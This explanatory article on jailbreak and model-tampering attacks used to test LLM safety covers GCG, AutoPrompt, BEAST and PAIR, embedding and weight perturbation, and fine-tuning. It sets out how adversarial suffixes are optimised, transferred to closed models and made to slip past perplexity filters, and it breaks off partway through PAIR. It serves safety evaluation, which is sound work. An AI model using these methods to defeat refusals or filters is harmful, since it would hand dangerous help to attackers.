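# Ten Attack Methods for Stress-Testing Language Model Safety: Five That Change the Prompt and Five That Change the Model

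## What the attacks test and how the ten methods are sorted

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers usually train it further so that it will not help with tasks such as building a weapon, and safety testers then attack the model to find out whether that training holds. Input-space attacks change only the text that goes into the model, while model-manipulation attacks, which newer papers call "model tampering", change the numbers inside it. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, tested five attacks of each kind against eight techniques for removing harmful capabilities. They expanded the study for a journal the next year in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025).

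### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *Welcome Llama 3*, an announcement by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token and was learned during training. Che and colleagues derived every model they attacked from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose vectors each have 4,096 numbers, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face. Its table of embeddings therefore holds about 525 million numbers.

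The vectors next pass through this model's 32 layers. Each layer mixes into a token's vector some information from the tokens before it, does further arithmetic on the result and outputs a vector of the same length. The numbers in these vectors are called activations, and researchers also describe them as latent or hidden because a user never sees them. The model uses the last token's vector in the final layer to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model answers questions in the same way, because answers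 tended to follow questions in its training text.

The weights are the multipliers used in this arithmetic, together with the lookup table. Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. A developer stores the weights and may publish them or have them stolen. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the model computes new activations each time. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) make the same distinction between training, which sets the weights, and prompting, which changes only the context and the activations.

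Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, *L* = −log *p*. If "all" came next in the example above, the loss is 0.82; if "that" came next, it is 2.53. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the calculation, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. A forward pass through the layers computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, *w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times.

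Several of the attacks rely on the fact that gradients can be computed for values other than the weights. The attacker defines a loss that is low when the model gives the harmful answer, then chooses which values to keep fixed. Fine-tuning, which is ordinary further training, changes the weights while the text stays fixed. The attacker can also keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the embeddings or activations. Tokens are harder to optimize because no token lies halfway between two others, so the attacker can only use the gradient to choose which replacements to try.

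### Refusing and not knowing

The training that testers attack comes in two forms, and success means something different for each. Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, describes the result as a smiley face on a network that still has its harmful capabilities, which may resurface under an unforeseen attack or after someone modifies the model.

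Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge from a model and keep the rest. It needs a forget set of texts whose content should be removed and a retain set of texts whose content should be kept. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages on hazardous biology as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The simplest method in their study, gradient difference, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set relative to its loss on the retain set, so that it predicts the biology passages badly but still predicts the Wikipedia passages well. Other methods work on the model's activations. Random misdirection for unlearning, for instance, disrupts the activations that hazardous text produces while keeping those for harmless text stable.

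An attack on refusal training is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Che and colleagues measured compliance with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully the model complied. An attack on unlearning is meant to recover knowledge, which they measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology (biology that could serve medicine or weapons). Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The original Llama model scored 70%, and the best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%.

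The two measures can give different results. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may well know the answer, while an unlearned model may be willing to answer but get it wrong. If the unlearned model has lost the knowledge, making it more willing to answer doesn't help an attacker. But a score near 25% doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a model that has the knowledge but fails to use it would score the same. Casper (2024), in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, a talk on the workshop version of the study, therefore treats research on refusal and unlearning as nearly one field, since in both, developers suppress a capability and attackers try to recover it.

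Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that an attacker can tune a string of tokens to a single question and force the model to output the correct letter, regardless of its knowledge of biology. Che and colleagues guarded against this by making every attack universal, so that one string, perturbation or weight change had to work for all the questions at once. No single letter is right for all of them, so a universal attack that raises the score has probably done something more general than force out one letter.

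### What a search for prompts can establish

Testers attack models partly to find and fix faults, and partly to inform decisions about release. Casper adds a legal motive, since a developer that identified a risk in its own evaluation report will have a weak case in court if that risk later causes harm. The usual method for all these purposes is to search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, but such a search has a built-in bias.

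If *h*(*x*) is the harmfulness of a model's reply to the prompt *x*, and *X* is the set of all possible prompts, then the worst case is the maximum of *h* over *X*. A tester can only try a smaller set, *S*, and the maximum over *S* is never greater than the maximum over *X*. The worst behaviour found is therefore a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. More prompts, or cleverer ones, can raise this bound, but they cannot make it an upper bound unless *S* covers every prompt that matters.

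Testing every possible prompt is impossible. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are 128,256<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>102</sup>, different strings of 20 tokens. Trying a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> of them. Twenty tokens is only a short sentence, and the Llama model accepts prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most possible strings are gibberish, but some gibberish strings also defeat safety training.

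A harmful reply proves that the model can produce one, but a failed search for one is only weak evidence that it can't. Casper's example is OpenAI's 2024 evaluation of o1-preview and o1-mini, which reported that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. Casper did not dispute the finding, but pointed out that it shows only the minimum harm the models could do. If an evaluator treats it as the maximum, any error will underestimate the danger.

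### Two reasons for changing the model

Manipulation is a real threat to some models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and a thief who obtains the weights of a closed model can do the same. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model without having its weights. In a 2025 summary under *model evaluation*, the research organisation FAR.AI advises companies and policymakers to treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin" as well, equally capable and available for any malicious use within its abilities. Tests of an open-weight model should obviously include what its users can do to it, yet Che and colleagues observe that Meta's published accounts of its attack testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight, do not mention any manipulation of the models.

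The other reason concerns closed models, to which outsiders can only send text. Che and colleagues borrow the safety engineering principle of testing a critical system under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use, and preferably more extreme. Engineers express the margin as a factor of safety, the load at which a structure fails divided by the load it should carry, and they design buildings to bear several times their expected load. Fine-tuning a closed model in the laboratory would be such an overload. If the model stays harmless after fine-tuning, a prompt is less likely to make it harmful.

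Casper proposes a mechanism for this. A successful manipulation attack probably exploits circuitry already in the network that produces the harmful behaviour, and some rare, untried prompt might activate the same circuitry. On this view, a tester who alters the model can learn that such a prompt may exist without having to find it.

The analogy is imperfect because tripling the load on a bridge adds more of the same measurable thing, while fine-tuning and prompting have no common scale. Manipulating a model could therefore miss a weakness that a clever prompt would find, since testers cannot search all possible changes to eight billion weights any more than they can search all possible prompts. It could also raise an alarm over behaviour that no prompt would produce. Engineers accept some false alarms in exchange for a safety margin, but a developer who has to withhold a product may be less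 willing to. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms. The principle still gives testers a good reason to try manipulating the model, but only experiments can show whether the results are informative. The early evidence is encouraging, since on 64 of 65 unlearned models the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt.

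### The ten methods

Che and colleagues divide model manipulation into latent-space attacks, which alter the embeddings or activations as the model runs without changing the weights, and weight-space attacks, which alter the stored weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework for such tests, keeps the same division. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) contrasts input-space with weight-space attacks in the same sense. The phrase "model manipulation" is less settled. RAND's *Model Manipulation* uses it for criminals or insiders altering, replacing or stealing a model to plant malicious functions, whereas the testers here want to see what was already in the model.

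| Method | Kind | What the attacker changes | Access needed to make the attack | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | Input-space | Tokens added to the prompt | The weights | Yes |
| GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) | Input-space | Tokens added to the prompt | The weights | Yes |
| BEAST (beam search-based attack) | Input-space | Tokens added to the prompt | Next-token probabilities | No |
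| PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) | Input-space | Wording, which a second language model writes and revises | The model's replies | No |
| Human prompt | Input-space | Wording, which a person writes and revises | The model's replies | No |
| Embedding perturbation | Latent-space | The embeddings of the prompt's tokens | The weights and control of the running model | Yes |
| Latent perturbation | Latent-space | The activations at a hidden layer | The weights and control of the running model | Yes |
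| Pruning | Weight-space | The least important weights, which become zero | The weights | No |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text | Weight-space | The weights, through further training | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to bring suppressed behaviour back | Weight-space | The weights, through further training | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Yes |

The access column shows what access an attacker needs to create an attack, but using the attack may require much less. For example, finding a GCG string requires the model's weights, but the result is text that anyone can paste into a chat window, and it may also work on other models. Someone who can only type prompts, however, cannot use an activation perturbation.

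Embedding perturbation is a borderline case, but it belongs with the manipulations because the altered vectors generally correspond to no token in the vocabulary, and no text that a user could type would produce them. It could also be called an attack on the input, since it alters only the model's representation of the prompt.

Both groups include attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't. Che and colleagues counted the backward passes in each attack and found none in BEAST, PAIR, the human prompt or pruning. BEAST uses perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts a text. PAIR and the human writer try one wording, then use the model's response to choose the next. Pruning ranks the weights with a formula that needs only forward passes, then deletes the lowest-ranked ones.

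Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text also differ from the other manipulations in purpose. Che and colleagues call both benign because neither trains the model to behave harmfully. Companies prune models to make them cheaper to run and fine-tune them for ordinary business, and these attacks test whether safety training survives those changes. Hossain and colleagues therefore count accidental as well as deliberate tampering.

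In the abstract of their workshop paper, Che and colleagues count five attacks of each kind without naming them. Their journal version also lists five input-space attacks, but six manipulations of the model: embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning, benign LoRA, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an efficient way to fine-tune that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them, whereas full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. The table puts LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning in one row, which brings the total to ten, because both train the model on text chosen to bring the suppressed behaviour back and differ mainly in how many parameters they train.

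That grouping comes from the table, not from either version of the study. The original five may have been the same six without full-parameter fine-tuning, since the workshop abstract and Casper's October 2024 talk mention only LoRA fine-tuning by name. This is a guess based on what they leave out. The grouping also hides the fact that LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning succeeded on slightly different sets of models in the journal version.

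The ten methods are a selection of known attacks, which Che and colleagues chose for the variety of their algorithms and their prominence in the field. They also tried many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with a long series of examples, and translation attacks, which put the request in another language, but dropped both after they consistently failed in their setting.

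## Automatic search for token strings: AutoPrompt, GCG and BEAST

AutoPrompt, GCG and BEAST are algorithms that choose tokens to add to the prompt without changing the model. Usually, the attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and appends a short string, called the suffix, whose tokens the algorithm can change. All three minimise the same kind of loss but find candidate tokens in different ways.

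### A loss over strings

Let *x* be the request, *s* the suffix, and *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>m</sub> the tokens of the target, which is the response the attacker wants. The loss is

*L*(*s*) = −Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *x*, *s*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>).

This is the next-token loss from training, except that the attacker changes the text before the target and keeps the weights fixed. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a target, the whole target has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02.

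The target is rarely a complete harmful answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gave two reasons. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign some of them a much higher probability than the one the attacker wrote. A string tuned to one answer is also useless for other requests. They instead targeted an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, of the form "Sure, here is …", expecting that a model that had begun to comply would continue. Targeting only the first word would be risky, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. For unlearned models, the target can be the correct answers to test questions. Che and colleagues used 64 multiple-choice biology questions for their string searches.

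Ordinary gradient descent can't solve this problem, because it moves in small steps and tokens are discrete. The attacker can adjust the embeddings in small steps instead, but the resulting vectors lie between those of real tokens, and turning them back into text means rounding each one to the nearest token. This rounding can undo the adjustments. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, adjusted the embeddings of harmful prompts until models complied, but rounding the altered vectors gave back the original prompts. That suited their purpose, but it wouldn't help an attacker who needed text to paste into a chat window.

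Zou and colleagues tried two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, that search a continuous version of the problem. The task was to make a model output an exact harmful string, and both methods failed on all 100 strings with both models tested. The methods that work use the gradient only to shortlist whole tokens to try.

### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed this kind of search in *AutoPrompt* for a harmless purpose, to find out which facts a model had learned in training. The models they studied, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, so earlier researchers had tested them with handwritten sentences such as "Obama was born in ___." A wrong answer could mean that the model had not learned the fact, or only that the wording didn't elicit it. AutoPrompt puts a few "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank and searches for triggers that make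 the right answers as likely as possible across a set of training examples. All questions about one relation, such as place of birth, share the same triggers.

At each step the algorithm takes one trigger position and estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token stood there. Let **e**<sub>old</sub> be the embedding of the present token, **e**<sub>w</sub> the embedding of a candidate, and **g** the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

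*L*(new) ≈ *L*(old) + (**e**<sub>w</sub> − **e**<sub>old</sub>) · **g**.

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes the slope at the current embedding stays constant all the way to the candidate's. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with **g** = (2, −1) and **e**<sub>old</sub> = (0.3, 0.2). A candidate at (−0.5, 1.0) has a predicted change of 2 × (−0.8) − 1 × 0.8 = −2.4, and a candidate at (0.1, 0.6) has a predicted change of −0.8, so the first candidate ranks higher. The current token's embedding is the same for every candidate, so ranking them requires only **e**<sub>w</sub> · **g**. One backward pass and one multiplication by the embedding table rank the entire vocabulary.

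The estimate is often wrong because a gradient describes the loss only very close to the current embedding, and swapping a token moves far from it. AutoPrompt therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist *k* tokens. It then runs the model once with each token in place to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one.

On a standard set of questions covering 41 relations, BERT answered correctly 31.1% of the time with handwritten prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method, and 43.3% with AutoPrompt's triggers. When classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, RoBERTa scored 85.2% with a handwritten prompt and 91.4% with AutoPrompt. The models were small by later standards, at 110 million and 355 million weights, but one full set of searches for the review task took two days on eight graphics processors.

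Most of the triggers the search selected were ungrammatical strings of words. Some were obviously related to the topic, such as sporting terms for a question about an athlete's position, while others had no connection that a person could see. Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and the answers in the training data from the triggers, because the search could otherwise have put common answers into the prompt. They also described prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, a limitation that later led testers to manipulate models directly.

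### GCG

GCG turned this search into an attack by giving it a new target and making one change to the algorithm. The name stands for greedy coordinate gradient. A coordinate is a position in the string, and "greedy" means that each step takes the best swap found so far without looking ahead.

Zou and colleagues describe the gradient in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding table picks out that token's embedding, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. By the chain rule, the entry of this gradient for token *w* is **e**<sub>w</sub> · **g**, the same estimate AutoPrompt uses to rank its candidates.

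AutoPrompt and GCG differ in which token positions they consider at each step. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. GCG makes a shortlist of replacements for every position, picks swaps at random from all the shortlists together, computes the exact loss for each and keeps the best one. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats the process.

Shortlists greatly reduce the number of strings to score. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 20 × 128,255 = 2,565,100 possible single-token swaps. Zou and colleagues kept the 256 most promising tokens per position, which leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and scored 512 of those at each step, or about one in 5,000 of all possible swaps. Their runs lasted 500 steps, so a full run scored 256,000 strings. Scoring every possible swap would mean scoring about ten times that many strings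 in the first step alone.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compared GCG with AutoPrompt, giving both the same number of steps and the same number of exact scores per step. The models were Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. The requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful strings and harmful instructions built for the paper.

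| Success rate (%) | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing one exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| A separate suffix for each request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix for 25 requests | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

AutoPrompt and GCG did about equally well at getting Vicuna to comply with harmful requests, because almost any attack worked there. GCG did better on the harder tasks, plausibly because AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever it picks a position where no replacement helps, while GCG can always change a token at another position.

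GCG finds a universal suffix by summing the gradients and losses from several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start. On Llama-2, the universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests not used in the search, whereas suffixes tuned to one request at a time succeeded on only 56%. A suffix that must work on 25 requests cannot exploit the quirks of any single one, which may make it more reliable.

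### BEAST

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, an attack that does not use gradients. BEAST builds the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, much as a model writes ordinary text. It keeps a set of partial strings, called the beam. At each step, it runs the model on every string in the beam to get the next-token probabilities, samples a few tokens from them, and appends each token to a separate copy of the string. It then computes the loss on the target for every longer string and keeps those with the lowest losses as the next beam.

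The table below shows one step with invented numbers. The beam holds two partial strings, A and B, and the algorithm draws two tokens for each.

| Partial string | Token drawn | Probability of the token | Loss on the target with the token added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "please" | 0.30 | 2.1 | Dropped |
| A | "with" | 0.12 | 1.6 | Kept |
| B | "and" | 0.25 | 1.9 | Kept |
| B | "as" | 0.08 | 2.4 | Dropped |

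The next step starts from "A with" and "B and". "Please" is dropped even though it was the likeliest of the four tokens, because probability affects only which tokens are sampled, and the choice of which to keep depends on the loss. "B and" is kept, although it is not the best string, because it may lead to a better one later. A token with a probability of one in a million might have cut the loss to 0.5, but it would almost certainly never have been sampled.

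That restriction is why BEAST's strings read more naturally than GCG's. Every token in a BEAST suffix was a fairly likely continuation of the text before it. GCG can put any token in the vocabulary at any position, and each swap may break up a sequence that made sense. Sadasivan and colleagues call GCG's suffixes gibberish.

The attacker can trade readability for success. Drawing more tokens per string gives BEAST more candidates to compare by loss, but it also lets in less likely tokens. With a beam of 3 strings and 3 draws each, BEAST broke Vicuna-7B's refusals on 66% of requests in 10 seconds per request. With 15 strings and 15 draws each, it reached 98% in 2.65 minutes per request. The larger version scores 225 strings at each of the 39 steps after the first, or 8,775 in total, about a thirtieth of the number in Zou and colleagues' GCG runs.

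Limited to one minute on a single graphics processor, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 82% to the larger Vicuna-13B. It also succeeded on 99% to 100% of requests to Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia, but these models had complied with 93% to 99% of the requests without any attack, so the results are almost no evidence of BEAST's effectiveness. Llama-2 refused every plain request, and BEAST succeeded on only 9% in one minute and 12% in two. Sadasivan and colleagues list this low success rate as a limitation. Their universal suffixes for Vicuna-7B, each tuned on ten requests, worked on 84% of 80 new requests.

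### What counts as a success

Many of these early success rates come from a crude test. A program searches the reply for typical refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about thirty such phrases, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "Hello!". Nonsense can therefore pass the test, while a detailed harmful answer fails if it mentions that the act is illegal. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of five replies to a request passed. In a sample of 50, however, human reviewers judged 96% of the replies harmful, close to the program's 98%.

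Later work mostly uses another language model to judge the replies, which usually lowers the scores. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the same attacks.

Li and colleagues made the comparison on four models, using a version of GCG that attacks one request at a time. They counted a reply as harmful only if both judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified it that way. The table gives their results on AdvBench.

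| Success rate (%) | GCG, by refusal phrases | GCG, by two judges | BEAST, by refusal phrases | BEAST, by two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4 | 29.0 | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 55.4 | 37.5 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.5 | 23.5 | 58.1 | 15.2 |

On Qwen3-4B, BEAST scores higher than GCG when success is measured by refusal phrases, but lower when judges rate the replies. The choice of benchmark matters too. On HarmBench, another set of requests, the judges gave BEAST 43.8% on Vicuna and GCG 21.9%. BEAST's earlier 24% on Vicuna was measured by refusal phrases, so stricter judging cannot explain why it is far below the 89% in the original paper. The two teams used different releases of Vicuna, and the original paper counted the best of five replies, which would have raised its figure.

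Automatic judges also make mistakes. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and the University of Maryland, compared three of them with hand labels on 800 replies to GCG attacks. All three overestimated the attacks' success on newer models, in the worst case giving a rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. StrongREJECT, the grader that Che and colleagues used, was the most accurate of the three, but it still gave 0.93 out of 1 to a sarcastic reply that answered a question about planting a bomb with gardening advice.

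### Newer models and larger budgets

GCG with its original target does poorly on many models released since 2024, though how poorly depends heavily on the conditions. Tan and colleagues' judged success rate fell from 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They attribute the fall to size, suggesting that the loss is more irregular in larger models and the search gets stuck. But the three models come from different developers with different safety training, and only the largest writes out its reasoning before it answers, so size is only one possible cause. They also scored about 20,000 strings per attack, a thirteenth of the number in the original GCG experiments, and a larger model may simply need a longer search. When the requests were for harmful computer code, the attack succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B three times as often, in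 12.3% of cases.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for GCG on Llama-3-8B and attributes this partly to its limit of one hour per attack.

Variants that search for longer do better. One of them, I-GCG, draws on a large catalogue of targets and changes several tokens in one step. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, tested it on six open-weight models and found an average success rate of 75%. That average overstates the attack's effect, because two of the models answered at least 97% of the harmful requests with no attack, and I-GCG slightly lowered their scores. The effect is clearer on Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 8% of the requests without an attack. I-GCG raised this to 44%, taking 29 minutes per request on a powerful graphics processor.

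A universal suffix is even harder to find for some of these models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a GCG search over 25 requests. The resulting suffix scored 0.28 out of 1 with StrongREJECT on new requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the score stayed below 0.05 even on the requests used in the search. The Qwen models complied, but with unrelated content about Marvel characters or fitness. Zou and colleagues had made their target response repeat the request to prevent this.

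Other researchers have each changed one part of the search. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies the position of the adversarial tokens, for example by putting them before the request instead of after it. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) trains a predictor to supply the gradients so that GCG can skip the backward pass. This saves less time the more strings the attacker scores per gradient. With 512 strings, as in the original GCG paper, the saving is small because forward passes make up nearly all the computation. Tan and colleagues let GCG occasionally accept a slightly worse string so that the search doesn't get stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when success was measured by checking for refusal phrases, but it made no clear difference when GPT-4o judged the responses.

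Researchers have now automated the design of the algorithms too. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 earlier attacks and had them write, test and revise new ones without supervision. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which screens messages for other models. An attack on it succeeds when it classifies a dangerous message as safe. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method, I-GCG, succeeded 48% of the time, and the agents' best method succeeded 80% of the time. Most of the gain came from combining and tuning known techniques. The older methods had reduced the loss almost to zero on the one request used for development but did much worse on new ones, which suggests that their weakness was partly overfitting.

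### Changing the target

Zhu and colleagues found two faults in the target "Sure, here is" that a better search cannot fix. One is that newer models often produce those words and then don't properly answer the request. Of the GCG attacks on Google's Gemma-2, 4% ended in a plain refusal and 85% in a reply that was incomplete or didn't seriously address the request. To check whether a weak search was the cause, they wrote the target words into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate rose only a little.

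The other fault is that some models rarely begin that way. Llama-3 tends to start with "Here" rather than "Sure", so part of the search goes toward forcing an unusual word. Removing that word from the target gave lower losses and more successful attacks.

Their remedy, AdvPrefix, picks the opening to suit each model and request. It collects candidate openings from models whose safety training has been removed, then scores each by how often the attacked model gives a full answer after that opening and how likely the model already is to produce it. The attack can also target several openings at once, using the loss −log Σ *p*(opening). If two openings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 1.20 when the attack accepts either opening and 1.61 when it targets only the more likely one.

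The headline rise in success on Llama-3, from 14% to 80%, is for attacks in which GCG chose all 40 tokens of the prompt and the harmful request did not appear in plain words. When the prompt contained the request and GCG chose only a suffix, success rose from 12.8% to 54.6% with 20 tokens and from 16.4% to about 70% with 40. On Llama-3.1, success with whole prompts rose much less, from 47.0% to 58.9%. The automatic judge that graded the attacks had also helped to select the openings, which could have inflated the results, but the improvements were also large when measured with three other judges. None of the replies contained seriously harmful information that was not already on the open internet.

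GCG's search procedure hadn't changed, so the low scores with the old target had greatly understated what these models could be made to do. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models against the standard opening, and that this training doesn't carry over to other openings. A tester whose GCG attack fails should try other targets before drawing any conclusion.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

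Because these searches produce plain text, an attacker can run them on an open-weight model and try the resulting strings on a closed one. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco models with 25 requests, then tested them on five commercial models with 388 other requests.

The best single suffix worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 1.8% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of requests, GPT-4 with 8.0% and Claude 2 with none. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%, although the paper's text gives 53.6% for GPT-4. Joining three suffixes into one long string raised success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the message and responded with a request for clarification.

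Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it. If so, transfer depends partly on how similar the two models are. It also depends on when the search stops. Over a 500-step run, transfer improved during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models kept falling slowly. The later steps apparently fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the open models that the closed models didn't share.

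These figures describe commercial models from 2023, which their makers have long since replaced, and the newer results above don't update them. Li and colleagues and Dubey and colleagues attacked only models whose weights they had. *Claudini* reports a kind of transfer, in which attack algorithms that the agents developed on three small models succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist hidden instructions. But only the algorithms transferred, and they still needed the new model's weights to produce each string.

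### Perplexity filters

Defenders can easily detect GCG's suffixes because they are gibberish, which has high perplexity. The perplexity of a text of *n* tokens is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub>)), where *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability a language model assigns to token *t*<sub>i</sub> given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of 0.0001, it is 10,000. A perplexity filter computes this value for each incoming prompt and blocks those above a threshold.

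Sadasivan and colleagues, citing *Baseline Defenses* and two other papers, note that perplexity filters can remove GCG's prompts. In their test, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. With one minute per request, the filter reduced BEAST's success on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%. With two minutes, BEAST's success rose to 96% without the filter but stayed at 70% with it, probably because the longer searches used wider beams, whose strings read less naturally.

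Such a threshold is hard to set. AdvBench requests are short, clean English sentences, and a service that blocked everything less predictable than them would probably also block computer code, rare languages and text with typing errors. A looser threshold would allow more of these legitimate inputs but also admit more attacks.

Attackers can also build the filter into their search. AutoDAN, a gradient-based method that Sadasivan and colleagues tested alongside BEAST, penalises high perplexity as it chooses tokens. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* takes its candidates from a separate text-generating model so that the strings make sense. It tests the strings against perplexity filters and guard models, which classify messages as safe or unsafe. The paper notes that real services may add automated monitoring, request limits and human review, which it did not test.

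A filter protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, and a gibberish suffix then works as well as a readable one.

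## Prompts in ordinary language: PAIR and human writers

A fluent prompt is much harder for a perplexity filter to detect than one of GCG's suffixes. People defeat refusal training with such prompts, for example by disguising a request as fiction, but writing them takes time and imagination. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an algorithm that uses a second language model to write them. PAIR only sends text to the target model and reads its replies, so it doesn't need the target's weights, gradients or probabilities.

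### How PAIR works

PAIR uses three models. The attacker writes prompts, the target is the model under test, and the judge decides whether a reply contains the harmful content that the tester asked for. For each harmful request, they repeat four steps:

1. The attacker writes a complete prompt designed to get the target to fulfil the request.
2. The target replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
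4. After a success, the search stops. After a failure, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

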